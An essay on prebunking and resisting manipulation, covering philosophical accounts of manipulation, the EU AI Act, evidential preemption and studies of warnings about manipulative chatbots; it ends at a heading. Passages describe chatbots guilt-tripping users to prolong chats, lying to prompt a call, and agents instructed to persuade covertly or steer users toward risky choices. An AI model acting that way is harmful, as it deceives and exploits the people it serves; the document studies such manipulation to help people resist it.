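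The defense works if training claims only to help people notice manipulation. Someone who calls a frightening but accurate headline manipulative may be right, although whether an emotional appeal is legitimate is a separate ethical question. But it is a problem if that person also stops believing the headline.

People find it difficult even to recognize when a statement uses no manipulation technique. In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, participants chose which technique a statement used, with "None of the above" as an option. When the statement wasn't manipulative, they correctly chose that option 44 percent of the time in the set about scapegoating, 39 percent in the one about taking things out of context and 58 percent in the one about discrediting. These averages cover the whole sample, so they reflect the difficulty of the task rather than the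 effect of the videos.

Some manipulation techniques may be easier than others to teach people to spot without making them distrust honest content. *Tune in to the prebunking network!* (2025) tested three videos, each about a different fallacy, and all three helped people detect that fallacy. Only the video on the straw man, which means misrepresenting an opponent's argument to make it easier to attack, improved their ability to tell fallacious from sound content. The video on moving the goalposts, or changing the standard of proof after someone has met it, appeared to make people distrust relevant content in general. This may be because a straw man is always a fault in an argument, whereas people often have good reason to ask for more evidence, and those requests can look like moving the goalposts.

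## When an emotional appeal is legitimate

Anyone evaluating resistance training needs some idea of what counts as manipulation to tell which rejections are mistakes. If every appeal to fear counted, a person who dismissed a true flood warning because it sounded frightening would have judged it correctly.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, shows why with ten tactics Irving might use to get Tonya to change her plans after giving her reasons hasn't worked. They include charming her, exaggerating the advantages of his option, making her feel guilty, playing on her fears, nagging her and threatening to sulk. People could reasonably call any of the ten manipulation, and most work through emotion, but it is hard to name a feature they all share.

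### Four accounts of manipulation

A common view is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this describes none of Irving's tactics, since Tonya keeps thinking about her choice while he nags or flatters her. It best fits the popular image of subliminal advertising, in which a message too brief to notice makes someone buy a drink without thinking. Real subliminal advertising almost certainly works far less well.

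A looser definition of manipulation counts any influence that doesn't work by giving reasons, which covers too much. A graphic film about texting while driving may tell viewers nothing new, and asking people to imagine being on the receiving end of their own behavior can appeal more to feeling than to fact, but neither seems manipulative. Defenders can reply that emotion is sometimes part of reasoning, but then they have to say which emotional appeals qualify, which is close to the question the definition was meant to answer.

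A second account treats secrecy as essential to manipulation. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Their *Online Manipulation* (2019) cites journalists' finding that Facebook allowed advertisers to target vulnerable teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless". A teenager who saw such an advertisement could not easily have known why it appeared at that moment.

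Manipulation can be done openly. Nagging is an everyday example: when a teenager nags a parent for a new phone, the parent knows exactly what is happening and what the teenager wants. Guilt trips and peer pressure are often just as open.

Noggle looks instead at the state of mind a manipulator tries to produce. In a 1996 paper, he argued that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short of those ideals. Examples include false beliefs, emotions that don't suit the situation, and attention to something that matters little to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago fits this account because he gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and irrational emotions.

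Emotional blackmail fits Noggle's account less well. If Irving truthfully tells Tonya that he will end their friendship unless she gives in, she may believe nothing false and feel nothing inappropriate. In 2025, Noggle widened the account to include choices people make against their better judgement. That would cover a parent who gives in just to stop a child's nagging, but not Tonya if she sensibly decides that the friendship matters more to her than her plans.

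In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk defends a fourth account, on which manipulators are indifferent to whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person. This covers nagging a parent for a phone, which works whether or not the parent has a reason to buy one. It also covers people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. They may not want anyone to believe a falsehood, but they choose what to share without considering whether it is true. Klenk used to call this attitude carelessness, but the word suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan carefully.

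A charity can also produce a good appeal while being indifferent to whether it shows donors a reason to give. Suppose it has two accurate leaflets about a famine and prints whichever raises more money in a trial. The donors still learn about a real need and respond to it. On Klenk's account the charity may have manipulated them, but they seem to have little to complain about.

Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation can cover every case. Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, it is more useful to identify the feature that prompted the accusation of manipulation and ask whether that kind of influence is a problem. This approach suits resistance training, where people judge particular messages and have little use for a general theory.

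### When an emotion fits

An emotion presents the world as being a certain way. Fear presents something as dangerous, guilt presents one's own conduct as wrong, and pity presents someone as suffering. The emotion fits if the world is that way. An emotion can also be the right kind but too weak, like mild unease about a fire at the end of the street, or too strong, like terror of a one-in-a-million side effect.

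An appeal to a fitting emotion can draw people's attention to a reason they already have. A driver may know that texting at the wheel is dangerous and still glance at the phone, because a familiar risk is easy to ignore. The graphic film makes the danger harder to ignore, and the danger is a good reason to put the phone away. By Noggle's standard, the film brings the driver's attention and fear closer to the ideal.

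An emotion can be useful without being fitting. A parent who says that a monster lives in the canal may save a child from drowning. The canal really is dangerous, but the child is afraid of the wrong thing. Once the child stops believing in monsters, they lose that reason to stay away from the water.

Nobody can tell from the wording alone whether an emotional appeal fits the situation. "Leave now or you may die" is appropriate when a fire is approaching the reader's street, but absurd when there is no danger. Even if emotional language is somewhat more common in false posts, that isn't enough to tell whether a particular fire warrants fear.

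### Four questions

The accounts suggest four questions to ask about an emotional appeal:

1. Are the stated facts true?
2. Does the emotion fit the facts, in kind and in strength?
3. Would the appeal still work if the speaker disclosed its aim?
4. Is there room to check the claim and refuse?

The first two questions come from Noggle's idea of faulty beliefs and emotions. The third comes from the hidden-influence account, and the fourth covers pressure, which that account explains poorly. A "no" to any of them is a reason to suspect manipulation, but not proof of it.

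The second question has to cover facts that the speaker leaves out. The car seller who truthfully mentions a passed inspection but conceals a failed engine satisfies the first question, but the buyer is still more confident in the car than its condition justifies.

Three pairs of messages show how the questions work. In the first, a fire service texts residents to leave because a wildfire is approaching, and a burglar sends the same text on another day to empty the street. In the second, a charity shows a hungry child in a famine it is working to relieve, and a fraudster copies the appeal and keeps the money. In the third, a distressed person is talking to a chatbot late at night. One chatbot says that the user's friend would want to know and suggests calling them. Another, when the user says goodnight, replies that it will be lonely and that leaving now is selfish.

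| Message | Facts true? | Emotion fits? | Survives disclosure? | Room to check and refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire service's warning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little time |
| Burglar's warning | No | No | No | Little time |
| Honest charity appeal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fraudulent charity appeal | Not about the money | Pity does, trust doesn't | No | Sometimes |
| Chatbot suggests calling a friend | Yes, if the friend is supportive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
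| Chatbot uses guilt | No good evidence | No | Probably not | Yes, but refusing feels unkind |

The practical difference between the two evacuation warnings is whether the resident can quickly confirm the warning somewhere else. The two texts are identical, so the resident can't answer the first three questions from the text alone, and a real fire leaves little time too. Thom Graham learned that his evacuation text was real when he reported it to the police.

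Pity is an equally fitting response to an honest charity appeal and a fraudulent one, because the child in the photograph may really be starving in either case. The fraudster falsely implies that donations will help the child. Teaching people to distrust pity would therefore make them suspicious of something both appeals share. Finding out who receives the money would help them much more.

Both chatbots mention how someone else will feel. Concern for a friend who would want to know is fitting, but guilt about logging off would fit only if leaving wronged the chatbot, and a user who leaves to sleep has done nothing wrong. The two appeals also differ in whether they would still work if the chatbot gave its reason. The suggestion to call the friend is no weaker when the chatbot adds, "I'm suggesting this because I don't think you should be alone tonight," but the guilt trip would fail on most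 people if it came with "I'm saying this because the company wants longer chats."

The company may never have planned the guilt trip. A system that developers train to prolong conversations could start using guilt because it keeps users talking. Klenk's account fits this case better than one that requires a deliberate plan, since such training rewards longer chats whether or not the user has a reason to stay.

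### Where the questions give no clear answer

Appeals to guilt are hard to judge because people disagree about what is wrong. Suppose a charity truthfully tells readers that they spent more on coffee this week than a family needs for food. Guilt is appropriate only if they should have given the money away. Readers who believe in a strong duty to help strangers will find the appeal legitimate, while others who agree on every fact will call it a guilt trip. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly suggests that if Tonya, the person in its example, plans to do something seriously immoral, making her feel guilty about it may not be manipulative.

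The same fact can also arouse different feelings depending on how the speaker phrases it. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90 percent survive than if they hear that 10 percent die. A surgeon has to mention one figure first, so some people argue that deliberately choosing the order can't be manipulative. The encyclopedia rejects this argument with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to shove a rival job applicant out the door. Similarly, a charity has to choose some photograph, but that doesn't justify one that badly misrepresents the people it helps. The questions don't settle how unrepresentative a picture can be before it arouses too much pity.

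Honest mistakes are another difficulty. If a forecaster gives a one-in-four chance of a flood and no flood comes, the warning was still accurate, and fear in proportion to that risk was fitting. But a forecaster might sincerely overestimate the risk and cause needless alarm. Philosophers who define manipulation as causing faulty states of mind disagree about how to judge fault in such cases. Some go by what the speaker believes, so on their view a sincere forecaster manipulates nobody, while others go by whether the belief or emotion really is faulty.

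Testing whether a tactic still works once disclosed can clear manipulative tactics and rule out acceptable ones. A company might admit that it made a companion chatbot affectionate to keep customers, and some customers might become just as dependent on it. Emotional blackmail also works when disclosed, because it works only if the other person understands the threat. But a friend who chats about football to distract someone before an exam might spoil the effect by saying why, though few people would object to the tactic.

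Showing that someone was manipulated doesn't settle whether the manipulation was wrong. In the encyclopedia's example, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He may have done the right thing overall, but it would have been better to help her without manipulation. A chatbot would raise the same issue if it falsely told a distressed user "your friend has been asking about you" to get them to call. Calling the friend might do the user a great deal of good, but the chatbot could have encouraged it honestly.

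So many cases are unclear that some disagreement is to be expected when annotators label chatbot replies as manipulative or not. A lesson that classifies every emotional appeal as either legitimate or manipulative will mark some reasonable answers wrong.

### How current rules draw the line

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its AI model to behave, accepts emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. Accuracy roughly covers the first two questions, but an appeal can satisfy both and still be irrelevant. If a chatbot reminded a grieving user of a real loss to sell a subscription, the sadness would fit the loss but have no bearing on whether to subscribe. The constitution describes what Anthropic intends, so it can't show how often Claude meets the standard.

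The European Union's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation by law, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a) applies only if four conditions hold together:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
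- The techniques aim to distort people's behavior materially, or have that effect, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
- The distorted behavior causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. Persuasion may present information "in a way that appeals to reason and emotions", but it must be open about the system's objectives, give relevant and accurate information, and leave people able to evaluate it and choose freely. These conditions closely match the questions about truth, disclosure and room to refuse. The passage doesn't separately address whether an emotion fits the facts, although the guidelines note elsewhere that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions.

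The guidelines describe manipulation as covert "in most cases", which resembles the hidden-influence account, but the law also covers open manipulation. *Recital 29*, a passage from the Act's preamble, includes techniques that people notice but "are not able to control or resist". A chatbot's guilt trip could therefore count as manipulation even if the user recognizes it. The law also doesn't require anyone to intend the manipulation. According to the guidelines, a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback that rewards them.

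The requirement of significant harm makes the ban much narrower than the philosophical accounts. The guidelines give two examples of companion apps. One makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behavior, which could lead to serious harm such as suicidal behavior. The other increases engagement by using human-like design and responding to users' emotions, but is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The ban may cover the first app but not the second. By that standard, a guilt trip that kept an adult chatting for ten more minutes would probably be legal, while months of guilt trips that made a vulnerable user dependent might not be.

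Children get more protection. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort behavior and are likely to cause significant harm. This ban doesn't require proof that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. Loneliness doesn't count as one of these vulnerabilities, because anyone can experience it, but exploiting a lonely person may still violate the first ban.

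The guidelines also allow some manipulation that benefits people. They would let a therapeutic chatbot use subliminal techniques to help users stop smoking. Security trainers may use AI to send fake phishing messages without telling trainees at the time, as long as this causes no significant harm. Resistance training can therefore lawfully use some of the techniques it warns about. The ban is also a poor guide to what such training should teach, since people may want to resist a lot of manipulation that isn't harmful enough to be banned.

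The guidelines aren't binding, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. The bans took effect in February 2025. About a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement, so nobody had yet tested these distinctions on a real chatbot. The EU amended the Act in June 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) lists new bans on tools that create fake nude images and on using AI to make child sexual abuse material, but its summary of the main changes doesn't mention the ban on manipulation. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval later that month.

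## How a warning in advance can shut out true evidence

A scammer could use McGuire's inoculation method, because it can protect a false belief as well as a true one. Suppose a scammer tells a victim that her bank will call the investment a fraud, and adds that banks say this about anything that takes money out of their accounts. When the bank does warn her, she has already heard its argument and has an answer ready.

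Later research gives no reason to think that inoculation protects only true beliefs. *Inoculation Theory Quick Look* (Kitsch, Cooley and colleagues, 2020), a review for a US military project, describes a meta-analysis of 54 studies in which inoculation protected attitudes better than supportive arguments or no treatment. Inoculation has also worked on disputed subjects such as animal testing and the legalization of marijuana. In the meta-analysis, the protection extended to arguments the treatment had not covered, so someone with an inoculated false belief might resist even a correct argument they had never seen refuted. The effect began to weaken after about 13 days, but a scammer in daily contact with a victim could easily renew it.

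In one experiment, a warning made an accurate message less effective. Banas and Miller found in 2013 that people were less persuaded by a 40-minute film clip promoting conspiracy theories about the September 11 attacks if they had first read a single page of text, called an inoculation, that argued against the theories. They also tested "metainoculation", a message that explained how inoculation works and asked people to consider both sides and think for themselves. This sounds like good media literacy advice, and it didn't dispute any of the arguments against the conspiracy theories. Yet Kitsch and colleagues report that inoculation protected people less well after they had read it.

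### Predicting what the other side will say

*Evidential Preemption* (Begby, 2021) describes a simpler way to weaken evidence in advance. In evidential preemption, a speaker makes a claim and warns that the audience will later meet evidence against it, implying that this evidence is misleading or that the speaker has already taken it into account. *Against Evidential Preemption* (Butzer, 2024) repeats one of Begby's examples. In 2015, the television host Bill O'Reilly told viewers that President Obama would blame falling wages on the recession he had inherited, but that the real causes were machines replacing workers and the high cost of doing business. O'Reilly only had to mention the recession argument, which an inoculation would have refuted.

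Begby argues that it can be rational for the audience to go along with this. People who trust a speaker's claim must also trust the speaker to have weighed the evidence properly, including the evidence that the speaker predicts. Begby adds that evidence changes beliefs less when people already expect it. This follows from Bayes' rule:

probability the speaker is wrong, given the contrary evidence ≤ probability the speaker is wrong / probability of meeting the contrary evidence

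If a viewer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that O'Reilly is wrong and is 90 percent sure of hearing Obama's explanation, hearing it can raise that chance to at most 56 percent.

Butzer replies that the viewer should have changed their mind earlier, on learning that other people disagree. Suppose someone asks a stranger the time, and the stranger says it is 2 PM but that other people may say 4 PM. That warning is a reason to doubt that it is 2 PM. If someone later says 4 PM, the listener's confidence may not fall further, but only because it should have fallen already. On this view, preemption makes people take a disagreement into account earlier but doesn't change how much it should count.

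Listeners can still reasonably disregard the contrary evidence when they have independent grounds for trusting the speaker more than the people who disagree. Butzer compares a law professor and a random passerby who both predict disagreement about a Supreme Court ruling on abortion. The professor's expertise justifies discounting what people in a bar say about it, with or without the prediction. But if the professor predicts that other constitutional scholars will disagree, listeners learn that equally qualified experts are divided, which is a reason to be less confident.

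Begby offers a harder case in reply to similar criticism from the philosopher Thomas Kelly. A listener has good reason to trust Smith and knows nothing about Jones. Smith warns the listener that Jones is unreliable and will say the opposite. Butzer answers that the listener should still give Jones's disagreement a little weight, as soon as Smith mentions it.

Butzer seems right about the prediction, but Smith has also commented on Jones's reliability. If Smith is trustworthy, that comment is evidence about how much to trust Jones. Begby treats attacks on a source as a separate form of preemption, which Butzer deliberately leaves aside. These attacks are more powerful because they can weaken everything the source says afterward.

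### How distrust weakens evidence

Suppose a reader gives a claim an even chance of being true. An honest source asserts it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. A manipulative source asserts it with probability 0.9 either way, because it serves the source's purposes. If h is the probability that the source is honest, then

likelihood ratio of the assertion = 0.9 / [0.1h + 0.9(1 − h)]

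The ratio shows how many times more likely the source is to make the claim if it is true than if it is false.

| Probability that the source is honest | Likelihood ratio | Belief after hearing the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6.4 | 87% |
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 0.10 | 1.1 | 52% |

A warning that lowers the probability of honesty from 0.95 to 0.50 therefore removes most of the assertion's value as evidence, without mentioning the claim itself.

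The warning helps the reader only if it is accurate. Suppose there are 1,000 such claims, half of them true. If half the sources are manipulative, the sources together will assert 450 true claims and 250 false ones. About 64 percent of the asserted claims are then true, as the warned reader believes, and a reader who still gave each one an 87 percent chance of being true would be overconfident. If 95 percent of the sources are honest, the sources together will assert 450 true claims and only 70 false ones. About 87 percent of the asserted claims are then true, so the warned reader's 64 percent is more than 20 points too low.

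That error matters when the reader has to act. Suppose acting on a false claim does three times as much harm as acting on a true one does good, so the reader acts only when at least 75 percent sure. The warned reader will ignore all the claims. If half the sources are manipulative, this is the right policy, because the harm avoided from 250 false claims is greater than the benefit lost from 450 true ones. If the warning was wrong, the reader loses the benefit of 450 true claims to avoid the harm from only 70 false ones, and the benefit lost is more than twice the harm avoided.

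This kind of distrust is also hard to unlearn. If a claim turns out to be true, the reader learns nothing about the source, because honest and manipulative sources assert true claims equally often. To learn that the source is honest, the reader would have to notice it declining to assert something false. One such case would raise the probability of honesty from 0.50 to 0.90, but people rarely notice what a source hasn't said.

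### Echo chambers as taught distrust

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains what happens when a whole community learns such distrust. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear from the other side, perhaps only because their friends share their politics. In an echo chamber, they may hear from outsiders regularly but have learned in advance to distrust them. Giving people the missing information can end an epistemic bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber.

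Nguyen illustrates this with an imaginary cult leader who teaches that ghosts from Mars control the minds of everyone outside the group. The leader predicts that outsiders will deny this and call the group a cult. When they do, the followers dismiss the denial and may trust the leader more for having predicted it. This added trust is a mistake, since outsiders would deny the story whether or not it was true. A correct prediction supports the leader only if the leader's account made it more likely than a rival account did.

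Once people accept the initial distrust, other steps may involve no obvious mistake. Normally, several weak sources can add up to strong evidence. If three independent sources each have an even chance of being honest, their agreement raises belief in the example from 50 to 85 percent. But suppose the reader has learned that outsiders are either all honest or all working for the same manipulator, with an even chance of each. Three sources then raise belief to only 67 percent, and a hundred more would add almost nothing, because the combined likelihood ratio can never exceed 2. Nguyen makes this point about conspiracy theories, which can lead people to treat many independent scientists as a single source.

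Hearing a true claim can even make people less confident in it if they think outsiders are liars. Suppose liars assert a false claim with probability 0.9 and a true one with probability 0.1. Someone who thinks that three quarters of outsiders are liars would go from 50 to 30 percent confidence in a true claim after hearing it from an outsider. Nguyen describes a similar real case, in which members of an online forum believed that a pizza restaurant in Washington was the center of a child trafficking ring. One of them entered it with a rifle, found no captive children and gave himself up to the police. The other members decided that he was a paid actor and took his report as further proof of the conspiracy.

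The same distrust can be justified in other circumstances. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to think that most people were untrustworthy and trying to undermine true beliefs. Begby (2022), in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, goes further, arguing that joining an echo chamber may be a person's best defense against systematic deception. People can't check most of what they need to know for themselves, so they have to decide whom to trust. Nobody can tell from the structure of someone's beliefs alone whether their distrust protects them or cuts them off from the truth.

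### Warnings that people can check

Some warnings are easier to check than others. A reader can look up whether a warning such as "This researcher didn't disclose payments from the drug's manufacturer" is true. If it is, it gives readers reason to doubt mainly what that researcher says about the company's products, and it doesn't affect other researchers' credibility. "Anyone who criticizes this treatment works for the drug companies" discredits every future critic, including those with no connection to the industry. If a critic denies being paid, people who believe the warning can dismiss the denial as what a paid critic would say.

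Even a specific accusation can have effects beyond its target. In *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024) had 292 Americans read invented news articles. In one, a health researcher claimed that a blood-pressure drug also relieved symptoms of menopause. The team scored readers' reliance on such claims from 0 to 10. The average was 6.87 when nobody challenged the claim, 5.17 when someone accused the source of a conflict of interest, and 4.62 when someone corrected the claim itself. With both the accusation and the correction, it was 4.17, about the same as when the article never made the claim (4.11).

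In a second experiment, 564 people also said how much they would believe new claims from the same source, such as one about a different drug.

| Accusation against the source | Belief in a person's new claims | Belief in a media outlet's new claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.86 | 5.89 |
| Conflict of interest | 4.60 | 4.70 |
| History of false claims | 4.10 | 4.63 |

Participants had seen no evidence against the new claims. Some extra doubt was reasonable, since the claims were on related topics and the accusation might apply to them too. But participants had no evidence for the accusation beyond the article itself, so a false accusation against an honest researcher would probably have done about as much damage. Ecker and colleagues had expected the conflict of interest to be more effective because it was a more specific reason for distrust, but the vaguer accusation of a bad record did more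 harm to individuals and about the same to media outlets. Someone who wants to discredit an honest critic may therefore not need to name a specific fault.

In memory experiments on warnings, people witness an event, read a later account of it and then hear that the account contains errors. *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* describes the "tainted truth effect", in which warned participants reject some details that the account reported correctly. According to *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, a meta-analysis found that warnings reduce memory errors more when they identify the misleading details. These warnings come after the information, so they don't directly test prebunking. But the findings suggest that a warning can name the error without becoming less effective, and people who know which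 detail is wrong have less reason to doubt the others.

### Whether teaching techniques avoids the problem

Supporters of prebunking can reply that it teaches people how to recognize manipulation techniques rather than whom to disbelieve. A reader who learns to spot a false choice between two options can find one in a speech by their own party as easily as in one by its opponents. The reader can also check whether the choice is false by looking for a third option. In the Bayesian example, the lesson should reduce the weight the reader gives to one bad argument without changing the probability they assign to the source being honest.

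If the training works that way, people should trust true messages that don't use the technique as much as they did before. Results from studies of games and videos conflict on whether training makes people more suspicious in general, so the defense may hold for only some training.

It is also weaker for the lesson in *Bad News* about discrediting opponents, because honest people have to discredit someone when they expose a fraud, as the FBI did when it emailed Karen. Nguyen's cult leader could use this lesson to tell followers that anyone who calls the group a cult is using a known manipulation technique. To prevent this, a lesson would have to explain how to check an accusation.

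Even if a lesson names no source, people may decide for themselves who is honest. Someone who notices a health agency using an exaggerated, frightening poster may trust its next announcement less, even if that one is plain and accurate. Ecker and colleagues found that distrust spread to new claims, which makes this plausible, but their participants had read an explicit accusation. A direct test would show trained and untrained people a source that uses a manipulative technique once, then measure how much they believe its later, straightforward claims.

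The choice of examples matters for the same reason. A teacher who took every example of manipulation from one party's speeches would teach students to distrust that party, even without telling them to.

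## Warnings about manipulative AI

The same chatbot can be honest in one conversation and manipulative in the next, because a company, a campaign or a fraudster can give it instructions that users never see. Learning to discount what chatbots say helps protect people from manipulation, but it also leaves them less informed when a chatbot is being honest.

Four studies published between August and October 2026 tested warnings about manipulative AI. The warnings ranged from a paragraph before the conversation to live labels on individual replies. In all four, at least one kind of warning made the AI less influential.

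### A short warning before the conversation

In the largest test, Orchinik and Rand ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans (*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, 2026). They tested a warning that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side of an issue.

Participants gave their view on a political topic, exchanged at least three messages with an AI model instructed to change that view, and then gave their view again. In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against the person's initial view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle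 of the scale.

Across both experiments, warnings cut attitude change by 48.1 percent (95% interval 36.8 to 59.5). Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the AI would argue for, but this made no reliable difference.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the warnings reduced attitude change by an average of 2.06 points, compared with an average change of 8.42 points among unwarned people. The ratio of these averages isn't 48 percent because the 48 percent figure averages the percentages from separate topics and conditions. Some of the change may have had nothing to do with the AI, since people who give an extreme rating often give a milder one the second time, and the AI was pushing them in that same direction. If so, the warnings removed more than 48 percent of the AI's influence.

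Orchinik and Rand estimated the warning's effect separately for factual and emotional appeals. These were two of the 32 estimates in their pooled analysis, which found no reliable variation in the percentage reduction (p = 0.97). The analysis therefore gives no sign that the warning worked better against emotion than against facts, although a test across so many estimates could easily miss a difference between two of them. One might expect a warning that improved judgement to weaken factual appeals less than emotional ones. But a one-sided selection of facts can also mislead, so people were not necessarily wrong to discount them.

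The warning had no significant effect on general trust in generative AI. The estimated fall was 0.83 points out of 100, with a plausible range from a fall of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning was targeted, at least to some extent. But people can keep their general opinion of AI and still discount everything it says in the conversation that follows a warning, so the trust question can't show whether they would have discounted accurate information too.

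### Disclosing the chatbot's purpose

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. In the week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether telling people this protects them from persuasion. Each of their 1,500 British participants talked to a chatbot promoting a policy on behalf of a campaign. In every group, the chatbot had the same instructions to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that aim.

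| What people saw | Participants | Shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 509 | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 494 | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 497 | 6.3 |

The label alone made no practical difference, and the results ruled out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. People probably learned nothing new from it. Even without a label, at least 98 percent knew they were talking to an AI, and almost 30 percent wrongly remembered seeing one.

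Disclosing the chatbot's aim and instructions cut its influence roughly in half. People who saw the disclosure argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and rated the chatbot about five points colder. They also thought less of the campaign's methods and favored stronger penalties for it.

It is unclear which part of the disclosure caused this. The disclosure revealed the chatbot's position and method, but also its instructions to hide its aim, which are themselves a good reason for distrust. A health service that openly used a chatbot to encourage vaccination would have no such instructions to disclose, so it might lose less influence.

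*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warning labels on AI that flatters users and agrees with them too readily. Labels describing this behavior and its effects changed people's opinion of the AI but did not reliably make them less susceptible to its advice. One possible reason is that sycophancy works by making people feel understood, which a label may not change.

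### Live labels on manipulative replies

Users who are warned only before a conversation still have to work out which replies to doubt. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested DISARM, an interface that labels manipulative replies as they appear. The 488 participants asked for advice from an AI agent with a harmful hidden aim. For example, an agent asked about managing money might steer the participant towards high-risk decisions.

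After the chatbot's third reply, people in the DISARM group saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure it used as emotional, cognitive or social. People could click on the reply to see the relevant words highlighted, the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. They could also open a summary of the manipulation so far.

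The 250 people without DISARM moved an average of 15.30 points on a scale from 0 to 100 towards the belief the agent was promoting. The 238 people with DISARM moved 3.30 points, or 78 percent less. They also trusted the agent less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement that it had good intentions was 3.51, compared with 5.02 in the other group. Their intention to follow at least some of its advice was 3.23, compared with 4.24. Since the agent had a harmful aim, this lower trust was justified.

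Smith and colleagues also measured trust in AI assistants in general, once before the conversation and once at the end of the study, again on a scale from 1 to 7.

| View of AI assistants in general | Without DISARM | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| They give useful, competent advice | 5.26 → 5.04 | 5.22 → 4.84 |
| They have users' best interests in mind | 4.60 → 4.54 | 4.61 → 4.18 |
| They are honest about their intentions | 5.03 → 4.52 | 4.83 → 4.26 |
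| I am comfortable acting on their advice without checking | 3.29 → 2.99 | 3.47 → 3.07 |

Every fall in trust was statistically reliable except the one for "best interests" in the group without DISARM. "Best interests" was also the only item on which trust fell reliably further with DISARM. The researchers told both groups about the agent's hidden aim before the second set of ratings. The falls therefore reflect the whole experience, including that disclosure, and don't show the effect of the labels alone.

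Some of this new caution may be useful, such as being less willing to act without checking. But after interacting with an assistant that the researchers had designed to mislead them, people also came to think that AI assistants in general give worse advice, even though that assistant was poor evidence about the ones they use at home.

### Warnings that people can dismiss

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) compared warnings given before a conversation with warnings given during it. The researchers had 150 Americans use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. They scripted ten of the chatbot's 28 replies to manipulate the user by flattering them, favoring a brand, claiming human experiences, slipping in topics the user hadn't raised, or encouraging something harmful.

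The participants were in five groups of 30. One group got no warning. Two groups read a briefing on the five kinds of manipulation beforehand, and one of these also practiced writing a manipulative message. For the other two groups, an animated dog beside the chat barked when a separate AI model detected manipulation. One of these groups could dismiss the warning, while the other had to write a reply before continuing.

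| Group | Followed the manipulative suggestions | Flagged the manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Live warning, can dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Live warning, must reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the live warning that people could dismiss reduced compliance significantly, by 18 points, or about two of the ten choices. With 30 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit from the briefings. The two live warnings did not differ reliably, so the results don't show that making people reply does harm.

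People in every group rarely flagged manipulation, and 80 percent never flagged a manipulative reply. The dismissible warning changed what people chose, but they didn't flag more replies or report more manipulation afterwards. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognizing manipulation and resisting it may be separate outcomes. People may also have seen little point in flagging a reply when the warning had already appeared.

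Some refusals may not have been good decisions. The best evidence that refusing helped comes from a choice between two real hotels, where the chatbot favored the one with the lower rating and higher price. Half of the unwarned group chose that hotel, compared with 13 percent of those who got the dismissible warning. Most of the other choices were about whether to accept a suggestion that came with some manipulation. If a chatbot praises someone's taste and then suggests a museum, the praise is no reason to skip the museum. Some of the drop in compliance may therefore come from people turning down good suggestions because of how the chatbot made them.

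### How the software finds manipulation

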